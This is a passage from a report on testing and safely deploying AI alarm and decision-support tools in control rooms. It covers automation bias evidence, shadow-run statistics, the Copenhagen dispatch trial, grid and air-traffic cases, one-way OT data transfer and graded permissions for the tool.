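The tool in the table misses 50 of 1,000 critical events. If the operator catches 90% of these 50, only five go undetected. The calculation is correct, but the 90% usually comes from operators working without the tool. Using that figure here assumes that the operator's failures are independent of the tool's, so that a miss by the tool does not make the operator more likely to miss the same event.

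There are two reasons to doubt this. First, the tool and the operator often depend on the same evidence. At Milford Haven, for example, both would have relied on the same false valve reading. Second, the tool changes how operators behave. If they have come to rely on it and catch only 40% of the 50 events it misses, 30 get through instead of five.

The 40% is invented, but there is evidence that people check less when an aid is better. Schuler combined 22 studies of people who did one task with an imperfect aid and another task by hand. When the share of alarms that were real was ten percentage points higher, people checked alarms about five points less often. When the share of silences that were correct was ten points higher, they checked silences about nine points less often. The sizes of these effects are rough because the data on checking alarms came from only three articles and the data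 on checking silences from only two.

Checking less is often sensible. To find the 50 events the tool missed, an operator would have to look through all 94,100 events it did not flag, which would take 784 hours at 30 seconds each. In practice, operators will find a missed event only if something else draws their attention to it, such as a pressure trend or a customer's call.

A more accurate tool can let more events through if operators check its output less carefully. Suppose a tool misses 50 events and operators catch 90% of them, so five get through. If developers halve the tool's misses to 25 and operators still catch 90%, two or three get through. But if operators relax and catch only 60%, ten get through. The improvement reduces the total only if operators catch more than 80% of the remaining misses.

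Few studies report how often people catch an aid's failures, but Lee and See cite one by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman. In one condition, people with a strong tendency to trust automation detected 53.4% of the failures, while those with a weak tendency detected only 18.7%. A company therefore can't protect itself by choosing sceptical operators, and even the better group missed almost half the failures.

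### Why the aid may still be worth having

An operator who relies too heavily on a tool may still do better than one without it. An operator who catches 90% of 1,000 critical events without the tool misses 100 of them.

| | Tool's misses that the operator also misses | Real alerts that the operator ignores | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | – | – | 100 |
| Independent check, no real alert ignored | 5 | 0 | 5 |
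| Heavy reliance, no real alert ignored | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Heavy reliance, 10% of real alerts ignored | 30 | 95 | 125 |

With heavy reliance, the total falls from 100 to 30, which is a good argument against rejecting a tool because operators may become complacent. But the figure of 30 depends on operators acting on every real alert, even though five in six alerts are false. If they ignore 10% of the real ones, the total rises to 125, which is worse than having no tool. In this example, false alerts do more harm than complacency. The totals also treat all events as equally serious, so evaluators should review each miss, as in an offline trial.

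Schuler's results offer some support for the view that people use aids sensibly, checking poor aids and saving their effort with good ones. On average, participants switched from mostly checking alarms to mostly following them when about 70% of the alarms were real. For silences, they switched at about 60%.

People can also lose much of the benefit of a good aid by disregarding it. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, participants had to decide whether a signal was present, sometimes with help from software that also gave its level of certainty. The software would be right about 93% of the time if it made misses and false alarms equally often. Participants still did poorly with its help, and used it much less efficiently than people working in pairs used each other's. Because they underused the aid so heavily, a company that worries only about operators following advice blindly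 may overlook the useful advice they ignore.

### Evidence on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice without enough checking, or to overlook what the automation does not flag. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, by Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, separates these two errors, linking wrong advice to automation bias and missing advice to complacency. Under that division, operators who overlook a problem because the alarm tool missed it are showing complacency.

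Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments that compared lower and higher degrees of automation. A higher degree could mean doing more of one function, such as analysis, or also performing a later one, such as choosing an action. The researchers measured the effects with Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1 and shows how consistently one ranking rises or falls with another.

| As the degree of automation rises | Average tau |
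|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 0.51 |
| Performance after it breaks down | −0.34 |
| Self-rated workload | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 |

More automation thus tended to help people while it worked but leave them worse off when it failed. The workload result was borderline (p of about 0.05), and individual studies found effects in both directions.

The contrast was sharpest in six experiments that compared automation for analysing information with automation for choosing an action. Tau was 0.68 for normal performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. An alarm tool makes the same change when it goes from grouping and ranking alarms to recommending what to do, so the finding seems a strong reason to introduce recommendations separately and later. But the −0.90 appears to be an average of only two experiments, because the other four had no result for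 breakdowns. Two of the meta-analysis's authors had worked on both of those experiments.

A breakdown in these experiments also meant that the automation stopped completely and people had to do its task by hand. This resembles a tool going offline mid-shift. An operator would notice that, but might not notice a chlorine alarm hidden in the wrong group. The evidence on breakdowns is therefore of little use for judging misses, although some measures of situation awareness did include failures to notice the automation's mistakes.

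Most of the 18 experiments used students. Jamieson and Skraaning, who discuss the meta-analysis, doubt that anyone can use experimental data to predict how people will perform with a reasonably complex system. They prefer to build design principles from evidence gathered in such settings. Their doubt applies to the benefits as much as the harms, so it is a reason to test the tool with working operators rather than dismiss automation bias.

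Short experiments also can't show what happens to operators' skills over several years. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave operators with the rest. Operators then get less practice at running the plant but still have to take over when the automation can't control it, which is when they need the most skill. *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* describes a similar change in security work, where fewer people have more responsibility for harder decisions.

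If an alarm tool diagnoses every routine pump trip, a new operator may first have to diagnose a fault unaided during a storm, when several faults occur at once and the tool also performs poorly. Bainbridge's argument applies more to a tool that states the cause and the remedy, even if a person must approve every action, than to one that only groups alarms and leaves the operator to work out the cause.

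### Which remedies change what operators do?

Giving operators the evidence behind an alert is one of the best-supported measures. Manzey and colleagues report supporting experiments of their own and cite a review by Bliss of how many people respond to every alarm or to none. Between 0 and 12% did so when they could check the alarms, compared with as many as 52% when they couldn't. An alarm tool can let operators check its diagnosis by showing the pump's recent flow and pressure beside it, so that they don't have to open another screen during an alarm flood.

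Confidence displays have had mixed results. In experiments that Schuler reviews, Wang and colleagues told people what share of an aid's positive identifications were correct, and those people relied on it more appropriately. Bagheri and Jamieson told people the aid's detection rate, and performance did not improve. This difference makes sense, because an operator who knows that the detection rate is 95% still can't tell that only 16% of alerts are real. Sorkin and colleagues found that alarms with four levels of likelihood helped only when people's other task was difficult. That would be promising for alarm floods, but the study had just six participants. In Schuler's own work, people adjusted to the aid slightly faster if they received likelihood information.

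The wording of the information may matter as much as the number. Hoffrage and Gigerenzer asked 48 doctors how likely a disease was after a positive test. The doctors worked out the right answer in 10% of cases when the information came as probabilities, and in 46% when it came as counts of patients. A control room could use its own records to display "16 of the last 100 alerts like this were real". However, the doctors had nothing else to do, and Schuler notes that researchers have not studied such counts extensively in people doing two tasks at once.

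Explanations can help operators by giving them evidence to check, such as the two readings behind a diagnosis of a burst main. They can also make a wrong answer more convincing, especially if it draws on real evidence, as most of the wrong diagnoses in Vyas and Mercangöz's study did. In a simulator trial, evaluators should therefore give some operators correct advice with an explanation and others incorrect advice with an equally fluent explanation. If the explanations make both groups more likely to agree with the advice, they have increased trust without improving the operators' judgement.

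Another option is to force a check, such as by making the operator open a trend or record their own diagnosis before the tool shows its answer. At the estimated peak of 50 items an hour for Northumbrian Water's tool, a compulsory one-minute check of each item would take 50 minutes of that hour. Manzey and colleagues' findings on workload suggest that people under such pressure would respond to alarms differently than when they have time to check. It would be better to reserve forced checks for advice that could do serious harm if it were wrong, such as advice to shut down a treatment works. Forced checks also don't help when the tool misses a problem, so the protected-alarm rule is still needed.

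Training can let operators experience the tool's failures before they depend on it. Earlier research had found that such training changes how people work with automation. Onnasch and colleagues looked for its effect, but none of the 18 experiments they analysed had used it. The water company could reuse its simulator test with the buried chlorine alarm as a practice session, then show operators what they had overlooked. To find out whether the training worked, it should test them some weeks later with a different kind of failure, because they may have learned only to look for chlorine alarms.

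## Shadow running and supervised live use

After simulator trials, the tool processes live alarms. The operators on duty don't see its output during shadow running, but they do during supervised live use.

### How a shadow run works

The company sends the tool a copy of its live alarms over a read-only connection, so the tool can't acknowledge an alarm or send a command. Building that copy can require a separate project. *Innovation Annual Summary 2024/25* (2025), from Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO), describes a separate environment for testing new ways of balancing the grid. The team had replicated the control room's data exchanges as a proof of concept, but still had to move them to NESO's own platform and add features before running genuine trials.

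The tool processes each alarm as it arrives and logs its output with the times when the alarm occurred, when it reached the tool and when the tool finished. The log should also record the software version and the network map in use. Nobody should be able to edit the log, because otherwise a developer could improve a prediction after learning what happened.

Supervisors who might pass hints to the operators shouldn't see the tool's output either. If an evaluator notices that the tool has flagged undisinfected water and the operators haven't reacted, the evaluator should phone the control room and record the call, even though this spoils the event for the trial. Evaluators could avoid that choice by reading the log only the next morning, but the company would still have had an unread warning on its server. This is a good reason not to continue a shadow run for longer than the evidence requires.

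Afterwards, evaluators list the critical events from work orders, complaints and other records, as in an offline trial, and compare the tool's output with what the operators did.

| | Operators responded in time | Operators responded late or not at all |
|---|---|---|
| Tool showed the event clearly | No change expected | Possible benefit |
| Tool buried the event | Possible new harm | Missed by both |

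The events that operators caught and the tool buried matter most, because operators might lose them once the tool reorders their screen.

If the tool shows Eastfield's chlorine alarm as a separate item at 02:20 and the operator opens the alarm at 02:31, the tool could have saved at most 11 minutes. It might have saved none, because an operator busy with the Hillside pump might have left the item unread until 02:31 anyway.

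### What live data can and can't show

Live alarms often arrive late or out of order. If Hillside's trip signal reaches the control room six minutes after the low-pressure alarms, the tool may already have reported a burst main and will have to change its answer. A replay reproduces this only if the old log recorded when each alarm arrived. During a shadow run, evaluators can count how often the tool's leading diagnosis changes and measure how long each wrong diagnosis would have stayed on screen.

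Sensors also fail in ways that a tidy data set hides. A broken flow meter may keep sending its last reading, so the tool treats an hour-old flow as current. The tool may also stop linking a pump's alarms to Hillside if a crew replaces the pump and the company gives the new one a different name. Technicians set off alarms when they test equipment, and a tool trained only on real faults may report these tests as breakdowns.

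The computers that run the tool can fail too. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested software that listened to emergency calls in Copenhagen. The service received 226,130 calls during the trial, but the software processed only 169,049 (about 75%) because its servers were too small. A shadow run at full call volume would probably have exposed this. Evaluators should count events during downtime as misses, because operators get no help from the tool then. At a water company, servers are most likely to be overloaded in a storm, which is also when operators most need the tool.

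A shadow run can't show how operators would respond to the tool's advice, or what would have happened if they had followed it. If the tool recommends starting a booster pump but the operator sends a crew, the live log only shows what happened after the crew was sent, so it can't establish which choice was better. Evaluators can ask experienced operators to judge the two choices, or try both in a simulator.

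### How long a shadow run has to last

Suppose the company has about four critical events a month, meaning events in which a miss could harm customers or wreck equipment. It wants to show with 95% confidence that the tool misses fewer than 5% of them. The exact formula behind the rule of three gives the number of events it needs without a miss:

0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) = 58.4

The company therefore needs 59 critical events, which takes about 15 months. Even then, the tool could be missing nearly one critical event in 20.

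A good tool may also fail this test by chance. If its true miss rate is 1%, it has a 45% chance of missing at least one of the 59. The company can plan a longer run that allows one or two misses and still supports the same claim.

| Misses allowed | Critical events needed | Duration at four a month | Chance that a tool with a 1% miss rate passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 15 months | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 23 months | 76% |
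| 2 | 124 | 31 months | 87% |

It has to choose a row before it starts. If it plans for 59 events but extends the run after a miss, the tool gets a second chance to pass, and the confidence falls below 95%.

Software updates cause a similar problem. A new version may miss different events, so strictly the count goes back to zero. A supplier that changes its model every month would never reach 59. The company can freeze the version for the length of the run, or test each new version on the saved live data, though that part of the evidence then becomes a replay again.

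Three water companies with four critical events a month each would together reach 59 in about five months, sooner than one company could alone. But the combined figure is only useful if the tool performs about equally well at all three, and five months may not include a winter.

### Filling the gap with replayed and simulated events

Few companies will wait 15 months. Suppose this company stops after six months, with 24 critical events and no misses. The upper limit for the tool's miss rate is then about 12%. To reach 59 events, the company adds 35 from old logs or a simulator. Staff can feed these into a test copy of the live installation, mixed with current background alarms, so that the added events pass through the same servers and connections as real ones.

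Replayed events happened on older equipment, and the tool may have been trained on some of them. Simulated faults and synthetic alarms spread only in the ways their designers expected.

Counting live and replayed events together is therefore risky. Suppose a bad tool misses 10% of live events but no replayed ones, because it has seen them before. Its chance of catching all 59 events would be 0.2% if they were all live, but 8% if 24 were live and 35 were replayed.

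The company should report the two sets of results separately, and use the extra events mainly to find particular weaknesses.

### Designing a supervised live trial

When operators first see the tool's advice, the original alarm list should stay complete and visible beside it. Operators can then find an alarm that the tool has buried, and keep working if the tool stops. Reading two lists is more work than reading one, so the trial may understate how much the tool could reduce workload. Automation bias may also lead operators to stop looking at the original list, so the software should record how often they open or scroll through it.

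Starting with one desk or one shift limits the harm from an unexpected problem. A day shift is convenient because the project team is at work, but a night shift has fewer people to notice an error. The trial should therefore include nights before the company extends it to other desks. Enthusiastic volunteers make a poor sample because they may use the tool differently from other operators.

Each recommendation needs an accept button and a reject button, with a short list of reasons for rejection, such as "wrong cause", "wrong equipment", "already dealt with" and "right, but not now". At this stage, pressing "accept" only records a choice. Operators shouldn't have to press anything during an alarm flood, so some recommendations will go unanswered. Of 100 recommendations, they might accept 60, reject 15 and leave 25 unanswered. The acceptance rate is then 80% of those answered but 60% of the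 total, and a supplier will prefer to report the higher figure. Neither figure measures accuracy, so someone who wasn't on shift should check a sample of both accepted and rejected recommendations against what actually happened.

The trial also needs a comparison group. Shifts should be chosen at random to see the tool's advice, with the tool kept in shadow on the others. Comparing this winter with the last one would mix the tool's effect with those of weather and repairs. Randomizing by alarm would also work badly, because an operator who sees the cause of one alarm in a flood learns something about the rest.

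Even a well-designed comparison may be too small to detect a change in missed emergencies. Blomberg and colleagues calculated that they needed 712 cardiac arrests to detect a difference of ten percentage points. The water company has four critical events a month, so it would need almost 15 years to collect as many. It will have to compare something it can measure more often, such as the time from an important alarm to the operator's first useful action, and review each critical event individually.

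Before the trial starts, the company should also write down what would send the tool back to shadow running. For example, it might stop if:

- the tool hides a protected alarm even once
- the tool buries a second critical event of any kind
- advice repeatedly arrives more than two minutes late
- operators respond clearly more slowly on shifts with the tool than on shifts without it.

The company can calculate beforehand how well such a rule would work. Over 20 critical events, a tool with a 1% miss rate has less than a 2% chance of missing at least two. A tool with a 20% miss rate has a 93% chance, so the rule would usually stop it. But the rule would fail to stop a tool with a 10% miss rate about four times in ten, so it can't replace the shadow run. Operators should also be able to switch the advice off at any time without asking permission.

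### The Copenhagen trial

When someone's heart stops, the emergency dispatcher has to recognise it from the caller's description, send help and talk the caller through cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR). The Copenhagen software estimated the probability of a cardiac arrest every second of a call and alerted the dispatcher if the estimate passed a set threshold.

The trial ran from September 2018 to December 2019. Whenever the software flagged a suspected arrest, a random number determined whether the dispatcher saw the alert. The software also recorded the time of each hidden alert, so Blomberg and colleagues in effect had a shadow run alongside the live one. They could also compare the software's accuracy with its accuracy in an earlier test on recorded calls.

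| | Software, recorded calls | Software, live calls | Dispatchers, live calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cardiac arrests recognised | 84.1% | 85.0% | 77.5% |
| Share of other calls correctly left unflagged | 97.3% | 97.4% | 99.6% |

The offline test predicted the software's live accuracy almost perfectly. An alarm tool with similarly stable results would pass both its replay and its shadow run. But the dispatch software's alerts made no significant difference to what dispatchers did, as the results for confirmed arrests show.

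| | Alert shown (318 arrests) | Alert withheld (336 arrests) |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time to recognition | About 1.7 minutes | About 1.7 minutes |
| Dispatcher started CPR instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |

The software raised its alert about 20 seconds before dispatchers recognised the cardiac arrest. After the alert, dispatchers took 20 seconds to recognise the arrest when they could see the alert and 22 seconds when they couldn't, so showing it gained patients only about 2 seconds.

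False alerts are one likely reason. In the group that saw them, 2,122 of 2,581 alerts (82%) were false, close to the five in six in the invented example of a tool that raises too many false alarms. Blomberg and colleagues also wish they had trained dispatchers more. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, a later discussion of the case, points out that the software did not explain how it reached its predictions. A dispatcher who disagreed with an alert had no evidence to weigh against their own impression of the call.

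There was also little room for improvement. The comparison included only arrests that the software had detected, and these seem to have been easier ones, since dispatchers recognised 90.5% of them without alerts. Even if dispatchers had acted on every alert, recognition would have risen by only 9.5 percentage points, slightly less than the difference the trial was designed to detect. The 95% confidence interval calculated from the trial's counts runs from about 2 points worse with alerts to 7 points better, so a modest benefit is still possible.

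If dispatchers had followed every alert in both groups, they would have recognised 54 more cardiac arrests. They would also have sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, an increase of 2.7%, or about 28 for each extra arrest recognised. That may be justified when someone's heart has stopped, but a water company might reasonably refuse to send 28 crews to working pumps to find one broken one.

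The trial couldn't test whether dispatchers came to take the absence of an alert as a sign that there was no cardiac arrest, because it compared only calls that triggered an alert. That excluded the roughly 167 arrests the software missed, out of 1,110 in the calls it processed. Dispatchers also had less reason to rely on the absence of an alert than they would in ordinary use, because the trial withheld half the alerts.

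Speech recognition has improved a great deal since 2019, so the accuracy figures are out of date. Better software won't necessarily close the gap between recognising more emergencies and responding to more of them, because that gap comes from how the tool presents its alerts and how staff react to them.

### TenneT's GridOptions

A power line is congested when it would have to carry more current than is safe. Operators can sometimes relieve congestion by changing how lines connect inside substations. This costs very little, but there are too many possible combinations of connections to search by hand. TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid, uses a decision aid called GridOptions to propose such changes for the next day.

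*GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes a deliberately small first version. It covers nine substations, and operators use it in the evening, when they check whether the next day's grid will be safe. The software calculates the load on each line under different grid arrangements, including the load if one part of the grid failed. It shows several strategies with their advantages and drawbacks, and the operator chooses.

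The software could generate new strategies every day, but the team decided against this for the first deployment because the calculations took too long and operators would have had to understand an unfamiliar set of plans each evening. Instead, operators receive a fixed shortlist, which the team updates perhaps once a month after reviewing new strategies with them. The software recalculates the effect of each listed strategy for the coming day. An alarm tool could do the same with its recommended responses, which would avoid the constantly changing advice that people struggled to follow in the formaldehyde trial.

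In calculations on forecasts, simple strategies often reduced the load on congested lines by 10–20%. Checking the strategies against real-time data was still future work.

*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of the tool in the control room with all eight senior operators who use it. Each operator worked through 11 small tasks. No one failed a task, four operators needed no help, and the average score was 90 out of 100. Trust averaged 69, and the group was neutral about relying on AI.

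The average workload score was 0.0 out of 100, the lowest possible, but it comes from only three operators, two of whom the researchers chose because they had done very well in the earlier tasks. There was no comparison without the tool, so the score can't show that GridOptions reduced workload. It probably reflects how easy the tasks were. The test included no bad advice or stressful situations, both of which the researchers suggest for future work. Neither account reports how often operators adopted a strategy in ordinary use or what happened to the grid when they did.

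GridOptions has reached supervised live use, in a setting where operators have an evening to think rather than a few minutes. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025), Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues describe it as a standalone tool that leaves people in full control. They want it to prove reliable, robust and explainable before anyone tries closer cooperation. Koster's *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (October 2025) still described its advice as one-directional.

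Other grid operators besides TenneT use such software. NESO found partly developed tools in operation at 13 grid operators in Europe, Asia and the United States, although *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) calls GridOptions the first tool of its kind in real control rooms. At most of the 13, support staff run the calculations and advise the control room. This puts another person between the software and the control room operator, which is a sensible way to start if there is time for the extra step.

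### AI4REALNET and air traffic control

AI4REALNET is a European research project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic, and TenneT is one of its partners. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NetWork operation*, the project's official progress report, covers the year to September 2025. By then the project had simulators for all three fields, 12 test scenarios and 62 performance measures, including measures of trust and workload. It also had software that imitates cyberattacks and equipment failures to test how well an AI tool recovers. The report describes simulator work and preparation for human trials, but no live use. The project is mainly useful to a water company as a source of test methods.

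Britain's Project Bluebird is also at the simulator stage. *Project Bluebird*, by NATS, the country's main air traffic control provider, describes AI agents that might one day advise controllers. For now the agents direct simulated aircraft themselves, and instructors judge them by the standards for human trainees. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes the test. An instructor watches three half-hour runs and grades the agent on skills such as safety and planning, and a certified assessor then decides whether it is satisfactory in each. To check the grading, the researchers had at least seven instructors grade each of 19 runs, with runs by human trainees and AI agents mixed together.

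The agents failed their first exam. In CANSO's *Exploring the potential of AI*, Richard Cannon, who leads the research at NATS, attributes this to processing power. The team had limited how far ahead one agent could plan to make it fast enough for a live exam, and it then struggled with long-term planning. An alarm tool could fail in the same way if its developers tested it with unlimited time and then had to simplify it for the control room.

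According to Silicon UK's *UK Researchers Develop Train AI To Aid Air-Traffic Controllers*, the project next aims to run a shadow trial that compares the agents' decisions with controllers' decisions on real-time traffic. The comparison will get harder as each run goes on, because once an agent decides to turn an aircraft that the controller leaves on course, the real traffic no longer matches the agent's plan.

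On 21 September 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began live use of SMART, a tool that suggests changes to flight routes and schedules, at three airports around Washington. FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* reports that the FAA plans to expand it gradually and that staff are supposed to review every suggestion before it takes effect. The tool is used by traffic managers, who plan the flow of flights, not by the controllers who keep aircraft apart. In KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (2026), the supplier's chief executive says that a person always decides, while a local congressman objects to his constituents being "guinea pigs" for an unproven system.

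Human approval answers only part of that objection. The people affected by the tool should also help to test it. Controllers don't use SMART, but they handle the traffic that results from its advice. WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026) reports that the controllers' union said it had no part in designing, testing or introducing SMART. TenneT, by contrast, involved its operators throughout.

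So far, the benefits of fewer delays and less wasted fuel have only been forecast. The FAA could measure them during the gradual expansion by choosing at random which regions receive SMART next and comparing them with regions that don't have it yet. Delays spread from one airport to another, so the comparison would need to cover whole regions rather than single airports.

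## Connecting the tool to operational and business systems

For shadow running and a first live trial, an alarm tool needs only a copy of the alarms and a screen. It can save staff more work if it also fills in work orders, sends crews or shortens the alarm list. But each connection creates another way for a wrong output to cause harm, so the company should add them one at a time.

### One alarm, from the pump to the crew

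The times in this example are invented. At 02:14 a sensor on the Hillside duty pump detects a motor overload. The station's controller, a small computer that runs the equipment, stops the pump and reports the trip.

| Time | System | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 02:14:00 | Controller at Hillside | Stops the pump and reports the trip |
| 02:14:20 | SCADA | Adds the trip to the ordinary alarm list |
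| 02:14:30 | Data historian, a database of past readings and alarms | Stores the alarm with its time |
| 02:15:00 | Copy of the historian, outside the control network | Receives the record |
| 02:15:30 | AI tool | Shows a first diagnosis on the operator's second screen |
| 02:18:00 | Work-order system | Receives a draft order after the operator accepts the advice |
| 02:20:00 | Crew's tablet | Receives the order after the operator checks and issues it |

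The ordinary alarm list shows the trip 70 seconds before the AI tool does. Alarms reach the list without passing through the tool, so the operator still has the list if the tool fails. Sending every alarm through the tool first would give the operator one tidy screen, but a server crash could then leave that screen empty in an emergency.

The last two steps take place outside plant control. SCADA may label the pump HLS_P1, while the work-order system uses an asset number and the crew needs a road address. Software has to match the three, and a mistake can send the crew to the wrong place even if the diagnosis is right.

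### Network zones and one-way transfer

Security engineers divide a network into zones, which are groups of equipment with similar security needs, and let data pass between zones only along controlled routes. The control zone contains SCADA and the original historian, and the business zone contains work orders and crew schedules. A buffer called a demilitarised zone (DMZ) sits between the two.

*Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and agencies from six other countries, recommends copying the historian's data one way into the DMZ. Business systems then query the copy, and nothing outside can open a connection into the control network. An alarm tool can read from the same copy.

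A company can enforce the direction with a data diode, hardware that physically carries data only one way. The sending side reads from the original historian, and the receiving side writes to the copy (OT Security Notes, 2026). Unlike a firewall, a diode has no setting that could open a route back by mistake.

A data diode ensures that data flows in only one direction, but it doesn't check whether the data is correct, so a false valve reading can still reach the tool. The receiving side also can't request a lost message, because it can't send anything back through the diode. Each message should therefore carry a sequence number so that the tool can detect gaps and warn the operator that some alarms may be missing.

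The main reason to keep the tool outside the control network is that attackers could use it as a way in. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* reports that intruders in a Mexican water utility's business network used commercial AI models to look for a route to its control systems. The security firm Dragos found no evidence that they got through. Greig's (2026) *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* describes recent attacks on hundreds of water systems in at least 12 US states. Much of the affected equipment was on the internet when it should not have been, had default passwords or none, and shared a network with other systems.

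An AI tool also needs frequent updates, a document store and often a lot of computing power, and engineers can manage all of these more safely if the control system doesn't depend on them. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) places most language models in the business zones, where they work on data exported from plant control, and places simpler predictive models closer to the equipment. Some suppliers, such as Emerson, put language models inside the control network. This can reduce delays, but a compromised tool would then be much closer to the pumps.

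With one-way transfer, the tool's advice can't travel back to the SCADA screen, so the tool needs its own screen and the operator has to enter any equipment command in SCADA by hand. Manual entry takes longer, but the one-way link also prevents the tool from sending commands. A company that later wants the tool to control equipment could add a second diode in the opposite direction, but NCSC advises against such a pair when software on the control side has to process the untrusted incoming data.

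### Six permissions, in order of consequence

The table lists what an alarm tool might be allowed to do, from the least serious permission to the most serious.

| Permission | What a wrong output can do | Can staff undo it? | Who must approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read data | Nothing directly, but the connection can leak data or slow other systems | They can close the connection but not recall a leak | The system's owner and the security team, before connection |
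| Display advice | Mislead the operator | Yes, until someone acts on it | The control room manager for the display, and the operator for each action |
| Draft a work order | Propose the wrong site, fault or priority | Yes, by deleting the draft | The operator or crew dispatcher, for each draft |
| Issue a work order | Send a crew to the wrong place | They can recall the crew but not the lost time | A named person who can see where all the crews are, for each order |
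| Hide or reprioritise alarms | Bury an alarm that needed action | They can restore the alarm but not the lost time | Alarm engineers and operations managers, for each rule in advance |
| Change equipment settings | Burst a main, drain a reservoir or spoil the water | They can often reverse the setting but not the damage | The operator for each command, within limits set by process engineers |

Even reading data carries risks. The network map that stops the tool from grouping Hillside with Eastfield would also show an attacker which pump supplies which hospital. CISA therefore lists network diagrams and asset inventories among the data that most need protection. Large queries can also disrupt other work, as National Grid feared when its staff extracted the NEAT data by hand.

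Hiding alarms comes after issuing work orders because people can't usefully approve it case by case. An operator would have to read each alarm before agreeing to hide it, which would save no work. People can therefore approve only the rule for hiding alarms, under the plant's usual management of change. But if a learned model decides each time which alarms to hide, there is no fixed rule to approve. It is safer for the tool to suggest a rule, such as hiding low-flow alarms downstream of a stopped pump, and for engineers to test it and program it into SCADA themselves.

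Where the tool hides an alarm also matters. If it shortens only the list on its own screen, the complete list remains in SCADA and the tool needs no access to the control network. If it changes the SCADA list, an alarm hidden by mistake also disappears from the list operators would fall back on.

The order of the permissions is only a rough guide to how dangerous an action is. Starting a standby pump for a minute may do less harm than sending out the only crew on duty. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) and its partners on software that plans and acts on its own, recommends classifying each action by its impact, its likelihood and whether it is reversible. The water company could do this for every type of work order. It might let the tool issue an order to cut the grass at a pumping station, but require a person to approve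 any order that uses the night crew.

### How a work order can cause physical harm

Suppose the company has one crew on duty, 40 minutes' drive from Hillside. Restarting the pump takes an hour, and the reservoir it fills will run dry at 05:14, three hours after the failure. If the crew leaves at 02:20, it arrives at 03:00 and has the pump running by 04:00, with 74 minutes to spare.

The company also has a pumping station called Hillside Road, 50 minutes from the crew in the opposite direction. If the work order names that station, the crew arrives at 03:10 and spends 20 minutes confirming that nothing is wrong. It then drives 90 minutes to Hillside and restarts the pump at 06:00, 46 minutes after the reservoir has run dry. Homes and perhaps a hospital lose their water even though the tool never sent a command to any equipment, and the low pressure can let dirty groundwater into leaking pipes.

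The operator can cancel the order at any time, but cancelling it helps only if the crew can still reach Hillside soon enough. If someone notices the mistake *t* minutes after the crew leaves, the crew needs *t* minutes to drive back to its starting point, 40 to reach Hillside and 60 to restart the pump. The reservoir runs dry 174 minutes after the crew leaves, so

2t + 40 + 60 ≤ 174

t ≤ 37

The operator therefore has until 02:57 to notice. The approval screen can help by showing both the destination and the site of the alarm on a map. The crew can also read the site's name back over the radio before leaving, which takes a few seconds and doesn't depend on the software.

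Even a correct order can do harm if it takes a crew that is needed elsewhere. Eastfield's low-chlorine alarm arrived at 02:19, a minute before the operator sent the only crew on duty to Hillside. The operator might still choose Hillside or wake a second crew, but needs to know about both problems first. The approval screen should therefore show how many crews are still available and which other alarms are waiting.

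An incorrect record can also be dangerous. If the tool marks a pump as disconnected from its power supply when it is still live, a technician who relies on the record could be electrocuted. Changing a safety record therefore needs the same care as issuing a command, even though the record is in a business system.

### The December 2025 guidance on AI in operational technology

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and ASD published the *Principles* with seven partner agencies on 3 December 2025. The voluntary guidance recommends that owners of critical infrastructure understand AI, decide whether they have a good reason to use it in OT, set up governance and testing, and build in human oversight and ways to fail safely.

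CISA and its partners conclude that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments" because they can invent plausible but false answers. Safety here means protecting people and property from physical harm, not protecting computers from attack.

The guidance doesn't define a safety decision, and alarm tools are a borderline case. An operator who reads a language model's explanation of why a pump stopped still makes the decision, but a model that hides a low-chlorine alarm has in effect made it, because the operator may never consider the alarm. On a cautious reading, a language model may word explanations but shouldn't prioritize or hide alarms. The proposed assistant for CERN's ALICE detector divides the work this way.

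The agencies are less strict about AI in general, advising owners to limit its active control of equipment without a human in the loop, partly because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. NCSC's later guidance, which CISA and ASD helped write, advises against giving monitoring, analytics and business systems any direct control over OT equipment. An alarm tool can easily meet this stricter standard because the operator can enter the command.

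Much of the advice would also help a buyer who isn't worried about attackers. Owners should check whether an established method meets the need before choosing AI. For alarms, that means first fixing the "bad actors", the alarms that go off most often. Owners should compare the number of false alerts with the number of real events. Their contracts should let them switch AI features off and require the supplier to report any sign that the AI can give improper advice.

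The guidance is weaker on missed events. Its worked example is a fictional tool that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. The example's targets are 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and rare false alarms, but it sets no limit on the share of failures the tool may miss. A control room that copied the example could approve a tool without knowing its miss rate.

### Enforcing permissions outside the model

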